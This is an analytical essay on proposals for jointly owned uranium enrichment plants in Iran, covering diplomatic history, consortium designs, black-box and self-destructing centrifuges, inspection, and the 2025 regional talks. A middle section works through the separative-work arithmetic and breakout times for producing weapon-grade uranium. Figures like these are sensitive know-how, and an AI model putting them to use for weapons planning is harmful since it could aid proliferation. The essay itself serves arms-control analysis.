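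Mousavian claims in his memoirs that France and Germany were ready to negotiate over the fuel rods but Britain blocked them at American insistence, according to Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012). He has an interest in showing that Iran was flexible, but his account fits Washington's behaviour that year. The United States also rejected a cap of 164 centrifuges, partly, the Arms Control Association believes, because it wanted no enrichment at all. That cap was too low for a working fuel plant. In *Agreeing on Limits for Iran’s Centrifuge Program*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) estimate that the Bushehr reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year and that a first-generation Iranian centrifuge produces one SWU or less.

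Iran intended its enrichment program to grow. On 18 July Hassan Rouhani, who then ran its Supreme National Security Council and later became president, proposed "initial limitations" at the Natanz enrichment plant, followed by negotiations on running it at full scale. In August the Europeans offered instead to guarantee fuel for Iran's reactors and keep a reserve of it in a third country if Iran gave up enrichment and related technologies, with a review after ten years. Iran rejected the offer within days.

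Iran began offering a role to foreign partners in September 2005. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said Iran was ready for "serious partnership with private and public sectors" of other countries in its enrichment programme. He called this the most far-reaching step Iran could take beyond the requirements of the NPT, according to DW's *Iran Makes Nuke Partnership Offer at UN* (2005). He also said at a press conference that the partners could come from the United States, according to a UN summary.

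Iran was also seeking closer ties with its neighbours. Mousavian (2013) recounts in *It is time for security cooperation between the Gulf states and Iran* that Rouhani had visited all six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council that spring. When a journalist asked Ahmadinejad about an earlier offer to share nuclear technology with Islamic countries, he answered that the NPT obliged its members to help one another. That answer was unlikely to reassure Western governments that were trying to stop the technology from spreading.

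Ahmadinejad did not say how large a share foreigners might hold or whether they could overrule Iranian managers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's President Refuses to Forgo Atomic Activities*, diplomats told reporters that the offer lacked detail and substance. Ahmadinejad made the offer in a speech in which he accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid", and he warned that Iran would reconsider if threatened.

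Ali Larijani, the chief negotiator, repeated the offer in a French radio interview early in 2006 and suggested that Iran might use "modern centrifuges, proposed by some American and British scientists", that could enrich uranium only to a limited extent. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog Arms Control Wonk, pointed out that no such machine exists, and the specialists he consulted guessed that Larijani meant a small plant. Larijani may instead have been loosely describing a plan that a retired British diplomat and a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just drawn up. The centrifuges in that plan would destroy themselves if anyone tried to convert them to make weapon-grade uranium.

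### A holding company of governments

Sir John Thomson, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, wrote *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006) with Geoffrey Forden, a researcher and former analyst for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. The paper started from an early 2005 report by an expert group convened by the IAEA on ways to put enrichment under several governments. Thomson and Forden kept the details of their proposal private for some months at official request, then published them in The Forward as *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*.

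Iran and the three European governments would sign a treaty to create a commercial partnership, with themselves as shareholders. Others could join, and an earlier version of the proposal mentioned Russia. The shareholders would provide the capital and divide the costs and profits. Their board would set policy, control the budget, and appoint an international company to run the plant at Natanz. Every shareholder would have people in that company, but non-Iranians would hold the key posts and form a majority on each shift.

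The partnership would lease all of its centrifuges. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment and buildings to the partnership. Urenco would lease it up to about 50,000 advanced machines, in batches over seven years or more, and the partnership would retire Iran's machines once the first batch was running. Iranians and Urenco staff would not have access to the workings of each other's machines.

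Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, gives the finished plant's planned capacity as 5 million SWU a year, almost half that of Eurodif. Thomson and Forden wanted the plant to fuel all twenty reactors Iran hoped to have by 2035, with about half the output left over for a fuel bank. The partnership would own the uranium and sell it at market prices, and Iran would buy its fuel like any other customer.

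Iran would get enrichment on its own soil, with its own scientists taking part. In return, it would promise not to enrich or reprocess outside the partnership. Urenco's founders had made the same promise about enrichment. Iran would also accept the Additional Protocol and further inspection rights written into the treaty. Thomson and Forden warned that American sanctions might continue anyway.

The proposals relied mainly on the consequences for Iran to deter it from breaking the agreement. If the government expelled its partners, it would have seized the property of several powerful states and shown, before it had a bomb, that it wanted one. Lewis thought such a seizure unlikely but considered it the plan's main weakness. He suggested, half seriously, removing some of the earth above the underground halls at Natanz so that bombs could reach them.

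The size of the plant gives his worry some force. Glaser and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,500 SWU to turn reactor-grade uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. A plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU a year does that much work in under three hours. Iran would first have to rearrange the cascades, which could take weeks, and the self-destruct devices might destroy the centrifuges. But if those devices failed, the partners would have built Iran a far more dangerous plant than it could have built alone.

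### Joint management of Iran's own centrifuges

By March 2008 Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges, and American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran stopped developing nuclear weapons in 2003. In *A Solution for the US–Iran Nuclear Standoff*, Luers, Pickering and Walsh (2008) argued that the United States should use this opportunity to offer direct talks and drop its insistence on zero enrichment. William Luers and Thomas Pickering were retired American ambassadors, and Jim Walsh was a security researcher at MIT. All three belonged to a group that had met privately with Iranian academics and policy advisers for over five years. Their article, which first appeared in The New York Review of Books, brought the idea to a wider American audience.

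Luers and colleagues proposed leaving more under Iranian ownership. Iran would keep its existing plants and centrifuges, but two or more other governments, perhaps France and Germany, would share in managing and operating them. The consortium would own anything built later. All the partners would contribute money and share the income from fuel sales. They doubted that Iran would accept the United States as a partner, but they wanted Washington to promote the plan.

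The consortium would begin with the 3,000 to 4,000 first-generation centrifuges that Iran then had or would soon have, and the partners would decide whether to add more or install better ones. Iran would produce no highly enriched uranium and separate no plutonium. It would keep its armed forces out of the work and do no nuclear fuel work, including research, outside the consortium. It would build only light-water reactors, the common type that runs on low-enriched fuel, and stockpile no more uranium than those reactors needed. The IAEA would inspect the plant but have no part in owning or managing it.

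In exchange, Iran could enrich uranium without facing international sanctions. Luers and colleagues also suggested that Iran could join the World Trade Organization, trade more with Europe and get equipment for its ageing aviation and energy industries.

They were much more specific than Thomson and Forden about punishment. A Security Council resolution would authorise the plant and set automatic penalties if Iran nationalised it or left the NPT. Automatic penalties would matter because Russia or China could veto new ones. The agreement would have no withdrawal clause and would bind Iran permanently, even if it left the NPT. If Iran cancelled the agreement, it would face the most severe consequences, "up to and most likely including military action".

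The plan was intended to end the threat of bombing, but it kept bombing as the last sanction. It would, however, have changed what Iran had to do to provoke an attack. In 2008 Israel and the United States were threatening force over Iran's growing enrichment capability, and they disagreed about how much was too much. Under the plan, the trigger would have been a single, unmistakable event, the expulsion of French and German managers from Natanz. That might have made war less likely, if governments worried by the capability itself were willing to wait for the expulsion.

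Luers and colleagues admitted that they had not worked out how the owners would settle disagreements or how to reconcile the venture with the UN sanctions already in force.

### Iran's proposal of May 2008

On 13 May 2008 Iran sent the UN secretary-general a package of proposals that called for enrichment consortiums "in different parts of the world — including in Iran", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Iran calls for uranium enrichment on its soil* (2008). This was the closest Iran had come to proposing a jointly owned plant in Iran in a formal document, but it gave few details and was much less precise than Iran's 2005 offers. The text did not mention Iran's existing programme or commit Iran to anything, according to the Arms Control Association's *Proposals Offered on Iranian Nuclear Program*. It proposed better safeguards in "different countries" without listing Iran among them, and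 left unclear whether companies or governments would run the consortiums.

The State Department replied that the Iranians "know what the requirements are", meaning the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment. In June the six powers wrote to Tehran that it was free to make proposals, but that formal negotiations required a halt in enrichment, according to the letter published by Security Council Report. They also offered to hold six weeks of preliminary talks, and to seek no new sanctions during that time, if Iran stopped expanding its programme. A meeting in Geneva in July ended without agreement.

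Even Thomson (2009), the scheme's main advocate, was unsure what Iran meant. In *Time is short, but a deal can be done*, he conceded that Iranian leaders had endorsed a consortium only briefly and without detail, and he wanted the Americans to ask them to explain. Washington would have had little to lose by asking seriously, and a vague answer would have been useful evidence that Iran wanted only the appearance of partnership.

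### The Princeton plan

The idea returned in 2014, while Iran and the six powers were negotiating what became the JCPOA. Alexander Glaser, Zia Mian and Frank von Hippel worked on nuclear policy at Princeton University, where Mousavian had joined them. They addressed the problem that any plant big enough to fuel the Bushehr reactor would alarm the West. Iran's 10,000 working centrifuges had a combined capacity of 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year. That was enough to make the material for a bomb from Iran's stock of reactor-grade uranium in three or four months, but it was less than a tenth of what Bushehr alone would need if Iran stopped buying Russian fuel in 2021.

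Glaser and colleagues proposed to address the two problems one at a time. For about five years the programme would stay national and keep roughly its current capacity. Iran would replace its first-generation centrifuges with a smaller number of second-generation ones, each about five times as productive. It could keep testing better designs and make parts for perhaps 10,000 of these newer centrifuges, but it would store the parts under IAEA monitoring. If Iran removed them, inspectors would soon notice, and it would need at least six months to assemble and connect the first thousand centrifuges. Iran would also convert its enriched gas to solid oxide within two or three months of producing it.

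During those five years, Iran, the six powers and other interested states would negotiate the second stage, in which the advanced centrifuges would go into a multinational plant for the region. The group suggested that no country should both make the centrifuges and host the plant, which would prevent a host from replacing broken machines by itself. This rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, since Iran was to make the machines. Either they would go to a plant in another country, which Iran had always refused as a substitute for its own, or the plant in Iran would use foreign machines and Iran's development work would be wasted.

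A year later the group's proposal came closer to a jointly owned plant in Iran. Iran's neighbours and one or more of the six powers would buy a share of Natanz, according to Princeton University's *After the Deal* (2015), a summary of an article in the journal *Science*. The purchase would bring foreign money into a plant that Iran had already paid for. Because all six powers already knew how to enrich uranium, their staff could have full access to the plant without learning anything dangerous, and Iran would not have to share its technology with the other partners.

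Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2015) added a timetable and a regional purpose in *Building on the Iran Deal*. Iran planned to expand its capacity more than twentyfold once the JCPOA's limits lapsed. The paper proposed that, before then, Iran and the six powers set up a working committee, invite neighbouring states to join and give themselves five years to agree on joint management and operation. All Middle Eastern states would limit enrichment to below 6% and ban reprocessing, and Israel would gradually give up its weapons material. The neighbours would gain a source of fuel and be able to see inside the Iranian plant, giving them less reason to build their own.

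Neither article proposed a specific penalty for a breach. The group relied on earlier warning and on the hope that Iran would find a rule for the whole region easier to accept. The United States left the JCPOA less than halfway through the five years.

### Why Washington and the Europeans declined

The American, French and British governments told journalists in 2008 that a consortium would make it easier for Iran to run a secret plant alongside the open one. Luers and colleagues accepted that Iranians would learn something from their foreign coworkers, but questioned whether that knowledge would be decisive, or more than they would have gained alone.

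Thomson and Forden argued that a joint plant would make a secret one harder to run. Foreign staff would get to know Iran's best centrifuge engineers by working beside them, and would notice if several with complementary skills disappeared. Inspectors in Iraq had learned to watch for such disappearances, according to a passage quoted in *Ferenc on a 2-Stage Iran Deal* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2014). Thomson made the same case to ministers in 2008 in his *Open letter to the UK Government*. He wanted international staff in the personnel office and the guard rooms as well as among the machines.

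This answer was stronger in 2006, when Iran would have had to take operators from Natanz to run a secret plant. Iran now has so many trained people that checking who is present at one site would reveal much less about a secret plant.

A British official also said that Iran would have to suspend enrichment before London would discuss a consortium. Thomson replied in 2009 that Iran had repeatedly said it would not suspend, that it already had enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb if it was enriched further, and that it was adding centrifuges with each month of waiting. He thought the choice was between a plant with foreigners in it and one without them. Luers and colleagues had similarly argued that zero enrichment would be the best outcome but that an unsupervised national programme was more likely.

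The objection that a consortium would reward defiance is mainly about the example it would set for other countries. A critic quoted by Dalnoki-Veress objected that Iran would win enrichment and international support after defying the Security Council and the IAEA's board, which was "hardly a model one would wish to see emulated". Saudi Arabia or Egypt, for example, might conclude that a state should build its centrifuges first and negotiate afterwards. Thomson and Forden did not deny that Iran deserved punishment, for its support of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and its human rights record among other things, but they held that preventing an Iranian bomb came first. They also argued that the NPT would survive only if states without nuclear weapons got something from it, and that a generous offer of shared plants might persuade those states to forgo national ones. The Princeton group responded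 to the objection by proposing multinational control as the rule for all countries, starting with Iran.

A consortium is plainly a reward for Iran compared with the Security Council's demand that it suspend enrichment. But the Thomson–Forden plan is a penalty compared with the position of Japan or Brazil, which own and run their enrichment plants, because Iran would lose control of its programme and remain under inspection. A state that wanted centrifuges for prestige or fuel would not choose Iran's route to that result, though one that wanted a weapons option might if it expected to expel the foreigners one day.

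The charge looks weaker after 2015, when the same governments accepted the JCPOA, which left Iran the sole owner of its plants. They got a smaller programme and closer inspection for a time, but they conceded more on ownership than the consortium plans would have required.

In a note to Dalnoki-Veress's article, Lewis found the proposals sensible but suspected that they were technical answers to a political problem. He thought that hostility between Iran and its opponents would leave a large risk under any design, and that even a good agreement might have no better than an even chance of lasting a decade.

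### Who could block a change of use

Iran's partners would want to be able to stop the production of highly enriched uranium and the addition of machines that would speed it up. Under the plans, the founding agreement would govern highly enriched uranium, so the owners could not authorise its production by vote. Authorising it would require a new agreement with every party's consent, which gives each party a legal veto.

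In Thomson and Forden's plan, the board would decide whether to expand the plant, but the account in The Forward does not give its voting rule. With four equal shareholders and majority rule, the three Europeans could refuse new centrifuges, but they could also cut production or close the plant. After its experience with Eurodif, Iran would be unlikely to accept that. Requiring unanimity for both expansion and closure would protect each side from what it most feared, but would cause frequent deadlock. Luers and colleagues left the choice of more or better machines to "a subsequent decision" of the partners, which raises the same question of how they would vote.

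A legal veto is only as useful as the partners' ability to enforce it in a plant surrounded by the host's soldiers. The plans differ considerably in that ability and in what would follow if enforcement failed. The last row below gives the time each plant would need to enrich reactor-grade uranium to one bomb's worth, calculated by dividing the 1,500 SWU required by the plant's capacity. It excludes the time needed to rearrange the cascades.

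| | Thomson and Forden | Luers and colleagues | Princeton group, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the centrifuges | Urenco, after Iran's own are retired | Iran for existing machines, the consortium for new ones | Iran and the foreign buyers of shares |
| Foreigners in the plant | Majority on every shift and in key posts | Shared management, no stated proportion | Joint management and full access |
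| Capacity, SWU a year | 5 million when complete | At most 4,000 at the start | About 100,000, enough for Bushehr |
| Enrichment work for one bomb | Under 3 hours | At least 4½ months | 5 to 6 days |

Thomson and Forden's plan would give foreigners the most control. Iranians could not change what the plant produced without removing most of the people on duty, and they would then depend on machines that they did not own and could not easily repair. Under Luers and colleagues' plan, Iran would own and understand the original centrifuges and could run them alone the day after its partners left. The shareholders in the Princeton group's plan would quickly notice if Iran changed how the plant was used, but they could do little to prevent it unless the rule separating the centrifuge maker from the host country applied.

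Thomson and Forden's plan has the strongest foreign control, but it would also have the worst consequences if that control failed. A more cautious design would combine their staffing and leased machines with a plant as small as the one Luers and colleagues started from. Its drawback is cost. Dalnoki-Veress doubted that a multinational plant using Iran's weaker centrifuges would make economic sense, and a later article on Hossein Mousavian's website found no economic case for any small Iranian programme, since the big suppliers have ample capacity and lower prices. Thomson and Forden's partners could hope for a profit, but the owners of a small plant would have to pay for it every year as a security measure, and their parliaments would have to keep approving the money as Iran's relations with the West improved and worsened.

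## Technical barriers to seizing or copying a shared plant

The host of a shared plant could expel its partners and run the machines itself, or it could use what it learned from the partners to build another plant in secret. Thomson and Forden proposed technical defences against both, but several critics doubted that they would work. The importance of those defences depends partly on how much a seized plant could produce before anyone reacted, which is fairly easy to calculate.

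### How fast a seized plant could supply a bomb

Suppose the host wants 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, a figure that analysts often use for one bomb. Centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium, so the feed F must equal the product P plus the waste W. The same is true of the uranium-235 alone. These two equations make up a mass balance:

F = P + W

x_F·F = x_P·P + x_W·W

Solving them gives the amount of feed:

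F = P · (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

Suppose the host starts with reactor fuel at 3.5% and leaves 0.7% uranium-235 in the waste. It needs 25 × 0.893 / 0.028, or about 797 kg, of feed, and is left with about 772 kg of waste. The value function V is 1.758 at 90%, 4.885 at 0.7% and 3.085 at 3.5%, so the separative work, P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), comes to

(25 × 1.758) + (772 × 4.885) − (797 × 3.085) ≈ 1,360 SWU.

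The table gives the same calculation for two other starting materials, using the more exact figure of 0.711% for the U-235 content of natural uranium. The last column is for a plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, roughly what one large power reactor needs.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in waste | Feed | Separative work | Time in a plant of 100,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
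| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,460 kg | 4,800 SWU | 18 days |
| 3.5% uranium | 0.7% | 797 kg | 1,360 SWU | 5 days |
| 60% uranium | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 5 hours |

The host can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste. In the second case, leaving 0.3% instead of 0.7% would save almost 100 kg of feed but raise the work to about 1,780 SWU. A government with plenty of feed and little time would accept the richer waste. This choice explains much of the difference between published estimates. Glaser and colleagues put the work at about 1,500 SWU, and Dalnoki-Veress gives a range of 1,500–1,600. If 15–20 kg is enough for a bomb, as Albright and Hinderstein assumed, all the times in the table fall by 20–40%.

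### Delays, stockpiles and what ownership adds

Five days is a lower limit, because it applies to cascades already arranged to make weapon-grade uranium. A cascade built for reactor fuel has too few stages to reach 90% enrichment in one pass, and the host's engineers would probably never have rearranged one at full scale. Princeton University described such plants as quick to reconfigure. Rearranging the cascades might take only days if the government had prepared in advance, but might take weeks if it had not. Turning the gas into metal and building a device would take months more, but the host could do that work anywhere, and its former partners would no longer know where the uranium was.

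Breakout time depends on both a plant's capacity and its stockpile, as the JCPOA shows. Voûte and Lincy (2021) estimate in *Beyond the IR-1* that Iran's first-generation centrifuge does about 0.8 SWU of work a year, so the 5,060 machines the deal allowed could do about 4,000 SWU a year. The deal also limited the stockpile to 300 kg of gas, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Iran could have enriched that into about 6 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but would have had to make the other 19 kg needed for a weapon from natural uranium. The total is about 3,950 SWU, or just under a year's work, which matches the breakout time the negotiators wanted. With the same stockpile, a plant of 100,000 SWU a year would need about two weeks.

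Strict limits on the stockpile help much less once a plant is big enough to fuel a power reactor. Dalnoki-Veress suggested placing a conversion plant beside the centrifuges to turn the enriched gas into solid oxide as soon as it left them. A host would then have to convert the oxide back into gas before enriching it further. But even with no enriched uranium, the large plant could make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium in 18 days, plus the time needed to rearrange its centrifuges.

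These calculations don't depend on who owns the centrifuges. A host with a quarter of the shares could make a bomb's worth of uranium as quickly as a host with all of them. Joint ownership could shorten the time, because partners who hope to make a profit, or at least cover their costs, have reason to want a bigger plant.

Foreign partners would still make a seizure riskier and more obvious, because expelling them would alert their governments the same day. How useful that warning is depends on how long Iran would then need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Dalnoki-Veress borrows a test from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, under which verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. With a plant of the size the JCPOA allowed, a prompt alarm would have left most of a year for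 sanctions, talks or military preparations, but with one that could fuel Bushehr, it might leave a few weeks at best.

In a 2008 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Bennett Ramberg, who had worked in the State Department, questioned whether anyone would respond even with enough time. He asked which countries apart from Israel would join the United States in using force after the Iraq war, and added that force had never reliably ended a nuclear weapons programme without military defeat, occupation or a change of regime. Luers, Pickering and Walsh conceded that the Security Council resolution in their plan might not deter Iran, but thought it would provide a basis for punishment. Their answer addresses the legal basis for a response better than its speed, because even governments that have agreed on penalties need time to assemble a force or for sanctions to take effect.

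### Urenco and the theft of its designs

If a plant has to be large, the remaining way to slow the host down is to keep it from understanding or controlling the machines. Among jointly owned enrichment companies, Urenco has tried to do this the longest. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. Glaser and colleagues note that Germany and the Netherlands merged their national plants into Urenco when it was founded. Urenco now has a plant in each of its three founding countries, so none of them depends entirely on a plant in another's territory.

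The centrifuges are made by a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco owns jointly with the French company Areva (now Orano). The firm supplies plants in Britain, France and the United States on a "black box" basis, meaning that the operators run the machines without access to their technology. Those three countries have nuclear weapons, so they would gain nothing militarily by seizing the machines, and the Dutch and the Germans have not tried to build a bomb. Urenco is good evidence that friendly states can run enrichment together and that operators can manage without the designs, but it has never had to restrain an owner that wanted a weapon.

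The consortium did lose centrifuge designs, however, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s, took them home. Pakistan based its P-1 centrifuge on a Dutch machine and its P-2 on a German one, according to Voûte and Lincy. Because the partners had shared their technology, one employee in the Netherlands could expose German work as well as Dutch. Khan later sold both designs to Iran. Iran's first-generation centrifuge is a version of the P-1, and its second generation began with the P-2.

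Even with stolen designs, foreign parts and a supplier who could answer questions, Iran took about twenty years to build a working enrichment plant. Khan's network sent incomplete P-1 designs and some components in the late 1980s, and fuller designs for both the P-1 and the P-2 in the mid-1990s. Iranian engineers first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s. By 2002 Iran had bought about 2,000 components and some sub-assemblies abroad. It finished a cascade of 164 machines in March 2006 and had 18 cascades enriching uranium by November 2007.

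The stolen machines were also poor. Written evidence to the British Parliament's Select Committee on Foreign Affairs described Iran's designs as based on outdated European technology and very ineffective by modern Western standards. Glaser and colleagues note that the Dutch used the machine the P-1 was based on in a small pilot plant but never commercially, and that Pakistan dropped the P-1 in the mid-1980s. The machines were still good enough to start the programme that Israel and the United States later bombed.

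A consortium in Iran that follows the Urenco model would need to restrict its own contractors as carefully as its Iranian partners. A black box keeps a customer or host from seeing the centrifuge design, but A.Q. Khan worked on the supplier's side, among people who needed access to the drawings.

### What a black box can keep secret

In The Forward, Thomson and Forden explained that they applied the method in both directions, with opaque barriers around the sensitive parts of both the Iranian and the European centrifuges. Everyone could still work on the pipes, the controls and the flow of gas through the plant. Russia also keeps the technology at Angarsk to itself, and it intends the centre there only for countries that do not plan to develop their own technology, according to *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008).

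The United States may soon try the black-box method in Saudi Arabia. Under a nuclear agreement signed in July 2026, the kingdom could eventually enrich uranium to as much as 20%. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites reports of a two-year study of whether enrichment there, with a black box protecting the American technology, makes commercial sense. American companies would run the site if the study favoured enrichment, according to the Atlantic Council.

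Black-boxing the centrifuges would protect their design much better than it would keep Iranians from learning to run them. Iranians who worked beside Europeans would learn to keep cascades stable and notice faults early, even if they never saw a rotor. Thomson and Forden accepted that Iran would learn some of these skills, but replied in The New York Review of Books that practice on state-of-the-art controls would be of little direct use in a secret plant built from Iran's cruder machines. That seems too confident, since much of what an operator learns about leaks or scheduling would apply to any plant.

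The worry about operating skill was more justified when these plans appeared. In an estimate reproduced by the Acronym Institute, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran faced significant technical problems in operating the centrifuges it had installed in 2007. Voûte and Lincy report that by August 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% with advanced machines of its own, including a cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges. Iranian staff would therefore have less to learn from European colleagues.

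European designs would still be valuable to Iran. Iran claims that an IR-6 can do 10 SWU a year, whereas Glaser and colleagues give about 100 SWU for Urenco's most modern machine, the TC-21. A secret plant that made enough material for one bomb a year from natural uranium would need about 6,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, 480 IR-6s, or fewer than 50 TC-21s. If Iran received Urenco's best machines, as Thomson and Forden wanted, the machines behind the opaque barriers would therefore be the most dangerous technology in the country.

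In a short introduction to one of Thomson's letters, Ingram repeats Thomson's argument that sophisticated black-box technology would be harder for Iran to reverse-engineer. After seizing the plant, though, Iran could open the machines and study them for as long as it liked. Iran's record suggests that it might need years to make reliable copies, but the partners could not make the technology secret again.

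A black box also does little to stop the host from running a seized plant. Lewis noted that Iran would have more trouble repairing complex centrifuges than simple ones, which he counted as a safeguard. But operators normally leave the rotors spinning permanently, and good machines seldom need attention. A lack of spare parts might cripple the plant after some years, but the host would have made the uranium it wanted long before then.

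### Centrifuges that disable themselves

To stop production within days, the centrifuges would have to fail as soon as the host misused them. Thomson and Forden's article in *Jane's Intelligence Review*, quoted by Lewis, suggests using the bottom bearing of the Urenco rotor, which is intricate and difficult to make. The designers might make it break if anyone stopped the rotor to rebuild the plant for highly enriched uranium, or the rotor might smash into its casing. Thomson and Forden thought that Iran would then need many years of development to use the centrifuges again.

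This mechanism responds to a stopped rotor, which is only an indirect sign of misuse. It might not trigger if the host kept the machines spinning and fed enriched gas back through them, and it might trigger during a long power failure. Israel cut the electricity to the underground halls at Natanz in June 2025, and a similar attack could destroy every centrifuge fitted with such a bearing.

Dalnoki-Veress proposed a trigger tied more closely to the offence. Instruments on the pipes already measure how enriched the gas is. If enrichment rose above a limit of less than 5%, they could automatically set off the mechanism, and an extra electrical circuit would then twist the rotor until it crashed. Special seals would damage the equipment if anyone tampered with them. The operator would be to blame for any destruction, since no foreign government would have triggered it. Dalnoki-Veress admitted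 that the system could make very costly mistakes and wanted it to warn an operator who had erred innocently. A longer warning would protect the plant better from accidents but would give a government that was breaking the agreement more time to get around the mechanism.

Lewis, writing on Arms Control Wonk, at first called the idea "too clever by half" and asked for real examples of a large industrial plant with a self-destruct mechanism. Luers and colleagues knew of no company that had shown interest in supplying the machines, and they doubted that governments would give Iran better centrifuges than it already had, with or without a device to destroy them.

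The Biden administration considered equipping an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia with either a remote shutdown system or a mechanism inside the plant to destroy the centrifuges. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium in possible Israel normalisation deal* notes that if Saudis had a physical presence at the site, they could block the shutdown or disable the mechanism. The problem would be worse in Iran, because Iranian staff would work in the plant and Iranian soldiers would control the ground around it.

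Iran also has good reason to distrust a switch controlled by foreigners. Its partners could use it to cut off the fuel in an unrelated dispute, much as France withheld Iran's uranium and dividends. Stuxnet had shown that hidden instructions could wreck centrifuges, and Dalnoki-Veress estimates that Iran lost a fifth of its machines to it. He found it ironic that Thomson and Forden had suggested sabotage while the virus was still at an early stage. An automatic trigger that no government could operate would suit both sides better than a remote one, though Iran would still have to trust that the foreign engineers had added nothing else.

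Without a trial on real machines, nobody can say how often such a device would fail when needed or go off unnecessarily, so relying on one to make a very large plant safe would be rash. In a small plant that would need at least several months to produce enough uranium for a bomb, a working device would add to the delay, and a faulty one would do less harm than in a large one.

### What resident staff would notice

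Foreign employees could warn of misuse less obvious than an open seizure. Ordinary IAEA safeguards let inspectors visit sites that hold nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the Additional Protocol extends their access to sites without it, such as centrifuge factories and research laboratories, and to uranium mines. It also lets them seek access to undeclared locations to resolve inconsistencies. Iran applied the protocol under the JCPOA but stopped in 2021.

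Even good inspection rights leave gaps between visits. Under the Saudi agreement, inspectors must give 24 hours' notice before visiting a site it covers, or two hours if they are already there. A foreign shift manager would already work in the plant and would not need to give notice. Thomson and Forden wanted Western technicians in the plant around the clock, Western accountants watching the business and Western managers taking part in every operating decision. A technician would know how the plant normally ran, and might question an unexplained valve change long before it affected an inspector's measurements. Accountants could ask why the company had ordered more bearings than its machines needed.

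They would be especially useful against diversion, the quiet removal of low-enriched uranium to feed a secret plant. Glaser and colleagues estimate that Bushehr needs 27 tonnes of 3.5% uranium a year. One bomb would require 797 kg of this uranium, about 3% of the annual amount. Luers and colleagues replied that the IAEA has been very good at accounting for nuclear material, and that governments generally wait until inspectors have left before attempting diversion. The second point is only partly reassuring, because a government that can expel foreigners can choose when the inspectors leave.

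Resident staff cannot replace inspectors. They work for a company that wants to keep the plant running, and the host issues their visas. An engineer who saw something odd might hesitate to accuse colleagues, or might tell a manager who preferred to settle the matter quietly. Inspectors have a legal right to demand explanations and report to an international board. The best arrangement would use both, with a direct, protected way for employees to report to the IAEA.

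### The plant that nobody shows them

Foreign workers can watch only the places where they work, so a consortium could run Natanz as agreed while a smaller, secret plant operated under a mountain at another site. The Saudi agreement has the same limitation. Its extra inspection rights apply only at sites where the two countries cooperate, and the Arms Control Association objects that such inspections cannot show that Saudi Arabia has no undeclared nuclear activity elsewhere.

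The shared plant would offer few indirect clues to a secret plant, now that the disappearance of a few engineers would mean less. Dalnoki-Veress considered tracking known experts with monitoring devices, but concluded that the experts would probably refuse them. Purchases abroad have also become a less useful clue. In 2011 the United Nations listed items that Iran needed for its centrifuges and could not make itself, but Voûte and Lincy think these are probably no longer choke points. Iran's better centrifuges also allow a secret plant to be smaller and easier to hide.

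The Additional Protocol would let inspectors search more widely, but they would need to know where to look. Environmental samples can reveal traces of uranium, but experienced operators leak less of it. Albright and Hinderstein also thought sampling over a wide area would be unreasonably expensive and Iran would probably refuse it. Lewis expected the main danger under any agreement with Iran to be secret sites rather than breakout at declared ones.

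A pledge to enrich only within the consortium would make any other centrifuge plant a violation. Nobody would have to prove that the plant's purpose was military, but someone would still have to find it.

Iran's stock of 60% uranium makes the search for a secret plant much more urgent. At the capacity Iran claims for its IR-6, a single cascade of 164 machines could turn 44 kg of it, enough for one bomb, into weapon-grade uranium in about twelve days, and the whole stock in about four months. Starting from natural uranium, the same cascade would need almost three years to produce enough for one bomb. Removing the 60% uranium or down-blending it (diluting it with less enriched uranium) would therefore slow a secret plant more than placing foreign staff in the declared one would. In June 2026 Kazakhstan indicated that it would help store the material as part of a wider agreement, but Iran was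 reluctant to give it up because of its value in the negotiations, according to RFE/RL's *Who Would Take Iran's Uranium?* (2026).

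## The regional consortium in the talks of 2025

After Iran's vague proposal of May 2008, the idea of a jointly owned plant appeared mainly in academic articles. It returned to the negotiations in May 2025, when Iran and the United States each proposed a version with Arab states of the Persian Gulf as partners. They were still arguing over where to build the plant when Israel attacked Iran.

### From an article to the negotiating table

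In 2023 Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, both of the Princeton group, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a multinational consortium could ensure that the Middle East enriched uranium only for peaceful purposes. According to Responsible Statecraft's *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*, von Hippel's two models were Urenco, whose members divide the work among themselves, and the arrangement under which Brazil and Argentina check each other's nuclear sites. He expected experts from each member state to visit the others' plants and judge whether the work was peaceful. Any decision that might bring a member closer to a weapon would go to the partner governments.

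In *Beyond Iran*, Mousavian (2025) argued that an agreement about Iran alone would not address the wider problem of proliferation in the region. He presented a Persian Gulf consortium as the first of two steps towards removing nuclear weapons from the Middle East.

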